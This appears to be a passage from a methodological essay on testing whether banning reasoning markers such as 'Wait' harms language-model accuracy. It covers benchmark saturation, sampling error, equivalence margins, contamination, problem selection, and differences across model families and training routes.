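A score also depends on which questions the benchmark contains and how many. If a model solves nearly all of them with or without "Wait", banning the word can't change the score much. If the benchmark has only 30 questions, a real change of several points can be hard to distinguish from chance. In both cases, an experimenter may report that accuracy did not change, and readers may conclude that writing "Wait" does nothing.

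### Benchmarks with little room left

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a model always solves 94 of them whether or not it re-checks its work. On the other six, re-checking raises its chance of success from 30% to 80%. Without re-checking, the expected score falls from 98.8% to 95.8%. The three-point drop looks minor, but the model has lost more than half its successes on the six problems where re-checking matters.

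The three text models in Wang and colleagues' NoWait study scored 90.0% to 97.5% on AMC 2023 without the ban and 95.5% to 96.7% with it. A model that scores 96% under the ban could gain at most 4 points from the banned words. These scores are fair evidence that the models rarely need the words on AMC problems, but almost no evidence about harder problems. Sampling error also shrinks near 100%, so an easy benchmark can give a precise estimate of an effect that could only have been small.

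*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest yet observed. By this definition, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. A suppression experiment compares a model with itself, so the relevant measure is how far that model scores below the ceiling. *SimGuide* (2026) tested different ways of describing a user's preferences, making the same five comparisons on three models. All five differences were significant on Llama 3.3 70B, three on GPT-4o, and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was closest to the ceiling.

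Strong models now score close to the maximum on the usual mathematics tests. The table gives the MATH-500 score that Kou and colleagues measured for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The other rows show the range of scores among the large models compared in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

| Benchmark | Content | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4% |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 97.1% to 99.2% |
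| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.0% to 93.5% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems | 44.6% to 59.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 26.7% to 46.9% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 3.1% to 23.4% |

Some developers no longer report MATH-500 scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, calls contests whose problems have a single final answer saturated for the strongest models but still useful for smaller ones. In May 2026 the best model on MathArena, GPT-5.5, scored 97% on AIME 2026 but 74% on ArXivMath, a set of 103 questions drawn from recent research papers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared the five models that led on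 the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Their scores differed by 1.3 points on SWE-bench, 9.1 on GPQA and 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The best test for a suppression experiment is one where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes makes mistakes it could have caught. For a small distilled model, that may still be AIME. A harder test isn't always better for studying "Wait". If a model scores 3% on CritPt, banning the token can lower its score by at most 3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model may fail because it lacks a fact that re-checking can't supply.

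### What 150 attempts can show

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model's accuracy is 66.7% and it attempts every problem five times. If all 150 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two such scores would extend

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.667\times 0.333}{150}}\approx 0.107$$

on either side, or about 11 points. The same calculation for NoWait's AIME results gives:

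| Model | Benchmark | Change with the ban | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | −2.0 | −12.1 to +8.1 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | +1.3 | −9.3 to +11.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | −0.7 | −11.1 to +9.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | +3.3 | −7.7 to +14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | +2.0 | −7.9 to +11.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | −2.2 | −14.7 to +10.2 |

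(Wang and colleagues describe five runs per benchmark, but Qwen3-32B's 64.44% under the ban is 58 out of 90 and can't come from 150 attempts. Its intervals therefore assume three runs with the ban.)

None of these results can rule out a loss of seven points. The average of all six is a gain of 0.3 points, with an interval of about 4.4 points either way, so even the combined results can't rule out a four-point loss. The interval in the last row also includes the 11.6-point loss that Song and colleagues found for the same model on the same benchmark. Chance alone could therefore explain why the two teams appear to disagree about this model, though it is less likely to explain the similar losses in Song and colleagues' other five models.

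### Runs and problems

These intervals are only approximate, because five attempts at one problem are not five separate problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$. The variance between problems, $B$, is the variance of $p_i$. The variance between runs, $W$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $n$ problems and $K$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

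$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{W}{K}\right)$$

More attempts reduce only the second term. If an experimenter cares only about those 30 problems, $B$ drops out. Usually, though, the problems are a sample of the kind the experimenter wants to learn about, so $B$ remains.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow a rough estimate of how much variance comes from runs and how much from problems. Ten runs of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If every problem had been equally hard, the standard deviation would have been about 9.1 points. It was smaller because problems that the model always or never solves add no variation between runs. The two standard deviations imply that runs and problems each contribute about half of the total variance.

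If the same split holds at 66.7% accuracy, $B$ and $W$ are both about 0.111. The interval then depends on what the experimenter wants to know:

| Comparison, with five runs per condition | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All attempts treated as independent | 10.7 points |
| New runs on the same 30 problems | 7.5 points |
| Similar problems, both conditions tested on the same ones | 9.2 points |
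| Similar problems, each condition tested on a different set | 18.5 points |

The third row is a paired comparison. It subtracts the two scores problem by problem, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel. (The figure assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the model's chances of success with and without the ban.) The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{W_0+W_1}{K}\right)$$

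where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the run-to-run variances in the two conditions, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the ban's true effect differs from problem to problem. If the ban helps on some problems and harms others, $\omega^2$ is large, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of noise for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation was usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models near 50% accuracy must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing itself requires no extra runs, only a record of which problems each model solved.

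### How much scores move between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran nine models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points if the attempts are independent. The largest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in their main results is 8.9 points.

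They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the difference between two ten-run averages still has a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of problems. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports similar variation across repeated evaluations on AIME 2024. With eight attempts at each problem, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 points for pass@8.

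Hardware and software can also change the result. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, although some of that spread would occur by chance. An experimenter should therefore run both conditions on the same machines with the same software.

The scoring program can also affect measured accuracy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its responses. If a word ban changes how a model phrases its final answer, measured accuracy could fall under a strict extraction rule even when the answers are just as good.

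*DecoyCount* (2026), a study of visual counting, measured the variation between runs before comparing conditions. Three repeats of every condition gave a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so the study treated differences smaller than 1.93 points between single runs as no difference. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) judged the effects of suppression against the spread of eight runs, which was under 5 points on AIME. These comparisons show whether an effect would probably recur on the same problems, but they don't account for how it might differ on other problems.

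Experimenters can also compare the unrestricted model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from one model, so the true difference is zero. If the method often finds a significant difference, its error bars are too narrow. The paper also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

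### Deciding what counts as no loss

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data are hard to explain if the true difference is zero. A result that isn't significant may mean that the ban does nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect what it does. To support a claim of no loss, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple procedure:

1. Before running the experiment, choose the largest difference that would still count as "the same", such as 2 points.
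2. Calculate the 95% interval for the difference.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2.

This is equivalence testing. If only a loss matters, a non-inferiority test is used instead, which requires only that the lower end of the interval be above −2. That is enough to claim that the model doesn't need the banned words. Claiming that the words have no effect requires both limits, because a large gain under the ban would mean that the words were hurting performance.

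The equivalence margin has to be small enough to be meaningful. *NOLLI* (2026), which compared models on English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 points and found the two languages equivalent for all 12 models tested. For four of them, a paired test also detected differences of up to 4.8 points. Both findings can be true because these differences fall within the margin, but a ban that lowered scores by 4.8 points would hardly show that the banned habit is useless.

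Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of measurement. Under the independent-attempts approximation, with a one-sided error rate of 5%, QwQ-32B's results under NoWait rule out losses greater than 10.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.6 points on AIME 2025. These experiments support the claim that accuracy fell by less than about 10 points, which is much weaker than the claim that accuracy did not change.

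Singh checked 16 published claims that compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely left its quality essentially unchanged. None had set a numerical margin for "essentially unchanged" in advance. Singh also compared original and compressed models question by question in 1,707 public evaluations. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that one version got right and the other got wrong was 12%. The two versions had identical scores in 145 evaluations, but they solved different questions in 128 of those.

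### How many problems would be enough

The share of problems on which the two outcomes differ determines how large a paired experiment needs to be. For example, a model might attempt each problem once with the ban and once without it, and get different outcomes on 20% of problems. If the ban has no effect on average, half of these are losses, solved only without the ban, and half are gains, solved only with it. If each loss is scored as −1, each gain as +1 and every other problem as 0, the average score is zero and the variance is 0.20.

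To get a 95% interval that extends 2 points either way, the number of problems must be

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.20}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}921$$

That is about 64 years of AIME problems at the current rate. It is also barely enough. If the ban truly has no effect, the observed difference will be slightly negative about half the time, and the interval will then extend below −2. To have an 80% chance of excluding a two-point loss, using a one-sided error rate of 5%, the experimenter needs

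$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.20}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}091$$

Singh also uses this formula for two-sided equivalence and describes the result as 80% power. But two-sided equivalence requires the interval to fall within both limits, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% requires about 4,280 problems.

Disagreement on 20% of problems would not be unusual, since the variances estimated above imply that two runs of the same model, both without a ban, would differ on about 22% of AIME problems. Much of this disagreement comes from random sampling, which repeated attempts average out. If $\omega^2$ is 0.02 and sampling contributes the other 0.18, ten attempts per problem in each condition reduce the variance to 0.038. An interval of ±2 points then requires 365 problems, fewer than MATH-500 or OlympiadBench contains. With unlimited attempts it would still require 192. On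 a single year of AIME, unlimited attempts would leave an interval of about ±5 points.

### Problems the model has seen before

If a model has memorised the answer to a test problem, it may get it right without working it out. Banning "Wait" or deleting the trace will then have little effect on its accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised 40% of a benchmark, and a ban lowers its accuracy on the rest by 5 points. The measured loss across the whole benchmark is only 3 points, and adding more problems of the same kind won't correct this underestimate.

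Some overlap between training and test problems is easy to document. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) combined 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and found that 53 also appear in the public training set of DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Removing these and two that overlapped with the paper's validation data left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025. Overlap doesn't prove that a model has memorised an answer, and finding no overlap with one training set doesn't rule out copies in another.

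A gain that disappears on newer problems is another warning sign. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning from a 7-billion-parameter base. It scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the base. On AIME 2025, it scored 7.8% and the base 8.7%. Several models showed this pattern, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to AIME 2024. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models, which may explain part of the lost gain.

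New problems help only if they are newer than the model's training data. *USA* (2026) notes that students took the two AIME 2025 papers on 6 and 12 February 2025, which makes them a cleaner test for models trained on earlier data. Many models released since then could have seen them. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces fixed numbers with variables to produce several versions of a problem. This was possible for 37 of 40 problems from AMC 2023, 24 of 30 from AIME 2024, and 25 of 30 from AIME 2025. A model can't answer every version correctly by recalling a single number, but it might still be relying on a method it has memorized.

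The most direct check for a suppression experiment is to ask the model for the answer without writing any reasoning. A model that repeatedly gives the correct three-digit answer to an AIME problem this way either remembers it or can work it out internally. In both cases, the problem is a poor test of whether the written reasoning matters.

### Choosing the hard problems

When most problems are too easy, keeping only those the model got wrong creates a large bias, because some of those failures were bad luck and won't repeat.

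This effect, called regression to the mean, can also make originally wrong answers seem to improve after a cut. The share of failed problems that an ordinary rerun would solve is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{1-\mathbb{E}[p_i]}$$

For a model at 66.7% on AIME, with the variances above, this is 0.111/0.333, or one third. A ban with no effect would therefore seem to raise accuracy on the failed problems from 0% to 33%.

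MathArena's Apex benchmark is a published example of such selection. Its developers collected difficult competition problems from 2025 and kept the 12 that none of the models they tried could solve, so those models' original scores on the set are all zero. If one of them solved a problem when rerun with a word ban, the improvement could not be attributed to the ban without comparing it to an unrestricted rerun with the same number of attempts.

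A separate calibration run removes this bias. The experimenter has the model attempt every problem several times, keeps the problems it solves, for example, 20% to 80% of the time, and discards the attempts. The model then attempts the remaining problems again, with and without the ban. Luck in the calibration run affects neither new score, so the comparison is fair even if some problems turn out easier than expected.

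Selecting problems by the unrestricted model's accuracy alone can still exclude the most informative ones. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time with re-checking and 40% without it, the experimenter would discard the problem as too easy, even though re-checking makes a large difference there. Selecting by average accuracy across both conditions, here 67.5%, would keep it.

An experimenter can also use difficulty ratings that don't depend on the tested model. MATH-500 labels each problem from level 1 to level 5, and *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results separately for the 262 problems at levels 4 and 5. On these problems, models trained on reasoning traces written with sight of the answer scored 72.5%, while those trained on traces written without it scored 92.6%, so even a fairly easy set can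 reveal a large enough loss. *NOLLI* used a separate model to set the difficulty of its puzzles. The levels carried over imperfectly. On one kind of English cipher puzzle, Gemini scored 82%, 80% and 36% from the easiest level to the hardest, so the first two levels were practically the same for that model.

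## Differences between model families and training routes

The effect of suppressing a token depends on the model as well as the problems. Two models with similar scores may write "Wait" at very different rates, may have learned the word at different stages of training, and may replace it with different phrases when an experimenter bans it. A 2-point loss in one model therefore doesn't predict the loss in another.

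### NoWait's comparison within Qwen3

Wang and colleagues found that the effect of the NoWait word ban varied widely within the Qwen3 family. They tested Qwen3-32B, which they label RL-based, and the 4B, 8B and 14B models, which were distilled (trained on a stronger model's outputs). All four lost similar amounts on AMC 2023, but their results differed on the harder AIME problems. On AIME 2024, the distilled models lost more than 5 points, while Qwen3-32B gained 2.0. On AIME 2025, the distilled models lost more than 12 points, while Qwen3-32B lost 2.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models can't reason properly without the banned words. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model depend on the structure of the traces it learned from, which the ban breaks up.

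The comparison can't separate the effect of RL training from that of size, because the RL-based model is also the largest. A model with 32 billion parameters may be less affected by losing its usual words than one with 4 to 14 billion.

The label is also too simple. Qwen (2025) described how it trained both groups in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Qwen3-32B went through four stages:

1. It learned from a small set of filtered solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.
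2. It trained with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. Further fine-tuning taught it to answer either with or without a trace.
4. It trained with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

The smaller models skipped these stages. They first learned to imitate responses from larger models. They then generated their own responses, and training moved their next-token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) divides the family this way too.

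Qwen3-32B also learned from another model's traces, and NoWait's word list came from that same model's traces. The distilled models trained partly on text they had generated themselves, so they are less likely to have learned only to copy a fixed structure.

Differences in the models' ability without the ban don't obviously explain the gap either. Qwen reported AIME 2025 scores, averaged over 64 attempts per problem, of 65.6% for the 4B model, 67.3% for the 8B, 70.4% for the 14B and 72.9% for the 32B. Size could still matter despite these similar scores, because a larger model may recover better when a ban keeps it from reasoning as it usually does.

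Chance could account for much of the difference. If each distilled model lost 12 points on AIME 2025, their average loss was about 10 points greater than Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B's ban condition seems to have had three runs, and I assume every other condition had five. The 95% interval on the difference is then about ±14 points if all attempts are independent, or about ±10 points for new runs on the same 30 problems. The similar pattern on AIME 2024 makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

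Other teams' results fit the division poorly. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B lost about as much on AIME 2025 as the other five models. In Xiang and colleagues' rerun of NoWait, the distilled 14B model lost about as little as the RL-based 32B one, and less than half as much as the distilled 8B one. If the training route determined the loss, the 14B model should have lost about as much as the 8B one. These results give little reason to treat "RL-based models don't need the word" as a general rule, though the training route may still matter.

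### Where models get the word

To study how models acquire the word "wait", Kou and colleagues counted its uses in the output of 120 models, mostly on MATH-500 problems. They focused particularly on zero-RL, which is reinforcement learning applied to a base model without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. In 17 of 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked the word, its frequency stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points.

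Some of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's improvement during training came from learning the prompt format rather than learning to reason. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 10.8% with the prompt used for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and 35.8% with a different one. After training, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 91.4%, and "wait" appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

The exception was General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, which went from almost no uses to 0.29 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues suggest that its base model may have had a latent tendency to write the word, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra scientific, reasoning and synthetic data. The same recipe on the 14B base model produced only 0.04 uses per thousand tokens.

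Fine-tuning on traces had a much stronger effect. Of 14 models that started from bases without "wait", 13 adopted it, apparently using a cutoff of 0.5 per thousand tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" 0.2 times per thousand tokens, so it would also count at the 0.05 cutoff used for zero-RL. It more often opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps". NoWait's list includes "but" and "maybe" but not "perhaps", so this model would have an easy substitute under the ban.

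In OLMo-3, the word arrived during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final training for reasoning. It went from at most 0.04 uses per thousand tokens to 4.03 in a stage whose data included thinking traces. Other families differ widely:

| Model | Base model | Training after the base | Uses per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Zero-RL | 0 → under 0.01 |
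| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Initial fine-tuning, then RL | under 0.01 → 4.42 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | Fine-tuning on traces | 0 → 1.56 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi-4 | Fine-tuning, then RL | 0 → 2.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 0 → 3.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Distillation | 0.03 → 3.03 |
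| OLMo-3-7B RL-Zero | OLMo-3-7B | RL from the base | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B | RL from the base | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Not released | Not fully disclosed | unknown → 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Not released | Undisclosed | unknown → 0.8 |

For Qwen3-8B and 14B, the training column follows Qwen's own report, but Kou and colleagues label these models as fine-tuned and then trained with RL. Small differences between rows mean little because the sampling temperatures differ, but a gap between 0.01 and 4 is far too large for temperature to explain.

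The first three rows are especially useful because the models share a base and a size. On the same 200 MATH-500 problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 91.4%, QwQ 89.6% and the distilled model 89.5%. A model can do well on these problems while almost never using "wait", though it may still revise its work using different words. An automated judge's labels suggest that 63% of QwQ's revisions opened with a listed marker, compared with 7.5% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The judge disagreed with human labels often enough that Kou and colleagues treat such figures as exploratory. If the figures are roughly right, banning the listed words would block the start of most revisions in QwQ but very few in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

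Kou and colleagues caution that their evidence on where "wait" comes from is observational, because the models they compare also differ in data and training recipe. The survey identifies the stage of training at which the word emerges, but not which examples led models to use it. The 18 zero-RL runs also cover only Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models with at most 32 billion parameters, all trained on English mathematics.

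Different RL recipes can move the rate of "wait" in opposite directions, even from the same base model. In OLMo-3's released RL run, the rate had risen to 1.58 times its starting level by step 400. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting level. Knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict how often it writes "wait", let alone how banning the word would affect it.

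### Rate of use as dose

Banning "wait" removes many markers from QwQ-32B's output but almost none from Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The ban is therefore a much stronger intervention on QwQ-32B, even though the experimenter changes the same token scores in both models.

The share of traces that contain a banned word sets a limit on the ban's effect. Imagine that the program draws each token as usual, but draws again whenever the token is banned. This gives exactly the same probabilities as setting the banned logits to minus infinity. If no banned token comes up during a trace, the trace is identical with and without the ban. Let $q$ be the share of unrestricted traces in which at least one banned token appears. Then, provided the token limit and scoring stay the same,

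$$|A_0-A_1|\le q$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are accuracy without and with the ban. Kou and colleagues sampled 800 responses from Open-Reasoner-Zero, and at most four of them can have contained the four uses of "wait". A ban on that word could have changed its accuracy on this sample by no more than half a point. Steady accuracy would be guaranteed, and would reveal nothing about whether re-checking helps.

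Adding common words to the ban avoids this limit. Nearly every trace contains "but", "now" or "any", so $q$ is close to 1 for NoWait's full list. But in a model that seldom writes "wait", a loss under the full ban would mostly measure the effect of banning ordinary connecting words.

How often a model writes a suppressed word also varies between benchmarks. OLMo-3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" 17.10 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K, 7.37 times on AIME 2024, and 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, where the prompt included the benchmark's standard worked examples. Finding that a ban on "wait" had no effect on MMLU-Pro would therefore not show what the ban would do on GSM8K, even in the same model.

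Trace length also affects how many times "wait" appears. QwQ-32B averaged about 15,200 tokens on AIME 2025 in Wang and colleagues' tests. A trace of that length would contain about 67 uses of "wait" at QwQ-32B's MATH-500 rate and about 12 at gpt-oss-120b's rate.

Experimenters should report these counts beside the change in accuracy, but shouldn't assume that every use matters equally. In OLMo-3's base model, 12% of uses only continued a chain such as "Wait, wait", and by the end of RL-Zero training 21% did. Removing one word from such a chain probably matters less than removing a word that starts a new calculation. Banning a frequent marker also disturbs the text more, so a larger accuracy loss in a model that uses the marker often could come from either lost re-checks or unfamiliar text.

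### Qwen models and random rewards

Many suppression studies use Qwen models, or distilled models built on them. Experiments with uninformative rewards give an independent reason not to generalise from that family. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8. A researcher who tested only this model might conclude that correct rewards hardly matter.

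*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced part of this contrast. It reports that random rewards clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, helped its instruction-tuned version much less, and gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little benefit or even harmed it. Much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to the prompt template, since the untrained Qwen model did about as well without the template.

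Memorisation is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* reviews a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without overlap with the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards activate stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math.

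However, the effect also occurs outside the Qwen family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model benefited from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on the other tasks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo-2 and found that one changed more than another even when both trained on identical responses with random rewards. How a model responds to reward therefore depends on the task and on what the model has already learned, and its family is only a rough guide to that response.

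None of these experiments tested "Wait", which Qwen2.5-Math hardly ever writes, but the same differences could distort a suppression result. Memorized answers can hide the harm done by a ban, and sensitivity to the prompt can make the unrestricted baseline artificially low. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen-Math's baseline can shift substantially when the prompt omits the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. Wang and colleagues ran most of their models without chat templates on open-ended problems but used templates for Qwen3, which adds another difference between the families in their study.

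### Larger and closed models

Evidence from other families and larger models is patchy. The largest model in the NoWait study was QvQ-72B-Preview, a model for images and video. The ban lowered its accuracy on image questions and also on the video benchmark MMVU, where it fell from 64.10% to 62.20%. Accuracy on VSI-Bench was almost unchanged, at 22.51% and 22.57%. Responses were 27% shorter on MMVU and 20% shorter on VSI-Bench. This model is larger than those in the text experiments, but it was also tested on a different kind of task, so its results don't show the effect of size alone.

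In 2026, Kou and colleagues also tried a more selective ban, which blocked "wait" only after steps where the model's next-token probabilities had shown little uncertainty. They wanted to remove unnecessary uses of the word and keep useful ones. In tests on four models, the ban failed the criteria they had set in advance. This is evidence against their rule for choosing which markers to remove, though a different rule might still work.

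Closed models are harder to study because developers may hide the reasoning or provide only a summary. An experimenter then can't count markers such as "Wait", block them inside the trace, cut the trace at a chosen sentence or resample from the middle. A summary may omit the markers, for example by reducing "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84" to a statement that the model calculated 84. Banning "Wait" in the visible answer would leave the hidden trace unchanged.

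An experimenter can ask a model not to use a word without access to its token scores, but can't check whether the model followed the instruction, and open models sometimes didn't.

Experimenters sometimes have only partial access to a model. The weights of openPangu-v2.1-Pro are not public, but Kou and colleagues could count "wait" in the thinking and answer text returned by the developer's interface. They found about 0.77 uses per thousand tokens, but the interface didn't let them turn thinking off. With this kind of access, an experimenter can measure how often a model uses a token but can't change it. For the strongest closed models, perhaps only the developer can run a proper suppression test.

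### Varying one factor at a time

Released models already allow better comparisons than one between a large RL-based model and several small distilled ones:

| Factor to vary | Suitable models | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training route | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | The fine-tuning traces |
| Size | Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | Accuracy without the ban |
| Family | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models | Pretraining and, slightly, size |
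| Amount of reinforcement learning | Successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 RL-Zero | Accuracy, length and rate of use |

QwQ-32B and the distilled DeepSeek model are a good pair for comparing training routes because both start from Qwen2.5-32B and produce "wait" often. Open-Reasoner-Zero has the same base and size, but it produces "wait" so rarely that it would mainly serve as a check for side effects. If suppressing NoWait's full list lowered its score by several points, removing "wait" could hardly be the cause.

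An internal experiment at Qwen came even closer to isolating the effect of the training route. Starting from one 8B checkpoint trained on finished traces, Qwen continued training with either reinforcement learning or distillation that matched a teacher's probabilities. Reinforcement learning raised the checkpoint's AIME 2025 score from 42.8% to 55.5%, and distillation raised it to 65.5%. Applying the same token ban to both versions would hold the base model, size and early training fixed. But the two versions differ by 10 points before any ban, so an experimenter would also need to compare them on problems where their accuracy without the ban is similar.

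The effect of size is easiest to study within the distilled Qwen3 models, which share a training pipeline. If the loss under a ban shrinks steadily from 4B to 14B, size becomes a more plausible explanation for Qwen3-32B's small loss. Qwen3-32B can also be compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a distilled model with nearly as many total parameters, though the match is only partial because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Without a ban, the two models score similarly on AIME 2025, at 72.9% and 70.9% respectively.

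Successive checkpoints can show what changes during training. OLMo-3 RL-Zero has public checkpoints from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning, over which the rate of "wait" rose from about 5 per thousand tokens to a peak of 17 and ended at about 12. If banning the word lowers the score by 4 points at both the first and last checkpoints, the added uses probably contributed little. If the drop grows, the added uses may help, or the model may just have become less able to continue without a word it now writes often. Measuring other properties at the same checkpoints can help separate these explanations. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this for truncation by tracking the causal importance of reasoning through a training run on hard mathematics problems.

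Comparing two models' losses also takes more data than measuring one. If the losses vary independently and equally, their variances add, so the comparison needs twice as many problems as the 1,921 needed for an interval of the same width on one model's loss. Repeated attempts at each problem reduce this number, but they don't show whether training the same model again would give the same result. OLMo-3's checkpoints come from a single training run, so attributing a change to the recipe requires at least a few more runs with different random seeds.

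## Controls that separate a working habit from a superstitious one

Running the same ban on more models shows how widely a result holds, but not what caused it. Finding the cause requires controls, extra conditions that each differ from the main one in a single respect. The right controls depend on what the marker might be doing.

### Operator, report or ritual

Kou and colleagues distinguish three accounts of a marker such as "Wait". If it is an operator, writing the word causes the model's next move, regardless of its ordinary meaning. If it is an honest report, the model has already detected an error, and the word indicates this but does not cause the correction. If it is a ritual, like the movements of Skinner's pigeons, the word does nothing and became common because training assigns credit noisily.

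An experimenter can insert the marker after a correct step, delete a marker the model wrote, or add an error to the trace and see whether the marker becomes more likely.

| Account | Insert after a correct step | Delete where the model wrote it | Inject an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | More revision | Less revision | The marker's link with errors weakens during training |
| Honest report | Little change | Little change | The marker is more likely after an error, increasingly so during training |
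| Ritual | No change | No change | The marker is equally likely with or without an error |

Kou and colleagues state most of these predictions. Two of them, the effects of deletion on a report and of an injected error on a ritual, follow from the definitions. More than one account can be true of the same word. For example, "Wait" could be a sign of an error and also make the model more likely to correct it.

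A word can be an operator, meaning that it affects what the model does next, without being a functional habit. For example, a word that makes the model re-check correct steps may only waste tokens.

A report can inform a reader even when it doesn't help the model. Suppose that in the pencil example the model has already detected that 74 is wrong, and would redo the multiplication whether or not it wrote "Wait". Deleting the word would not reduce accuracy, but a reader could still use it to find the mistake in the trace. The word is not a superstition, because the model writes it in response to the error and not because it once happened to precede a reward.

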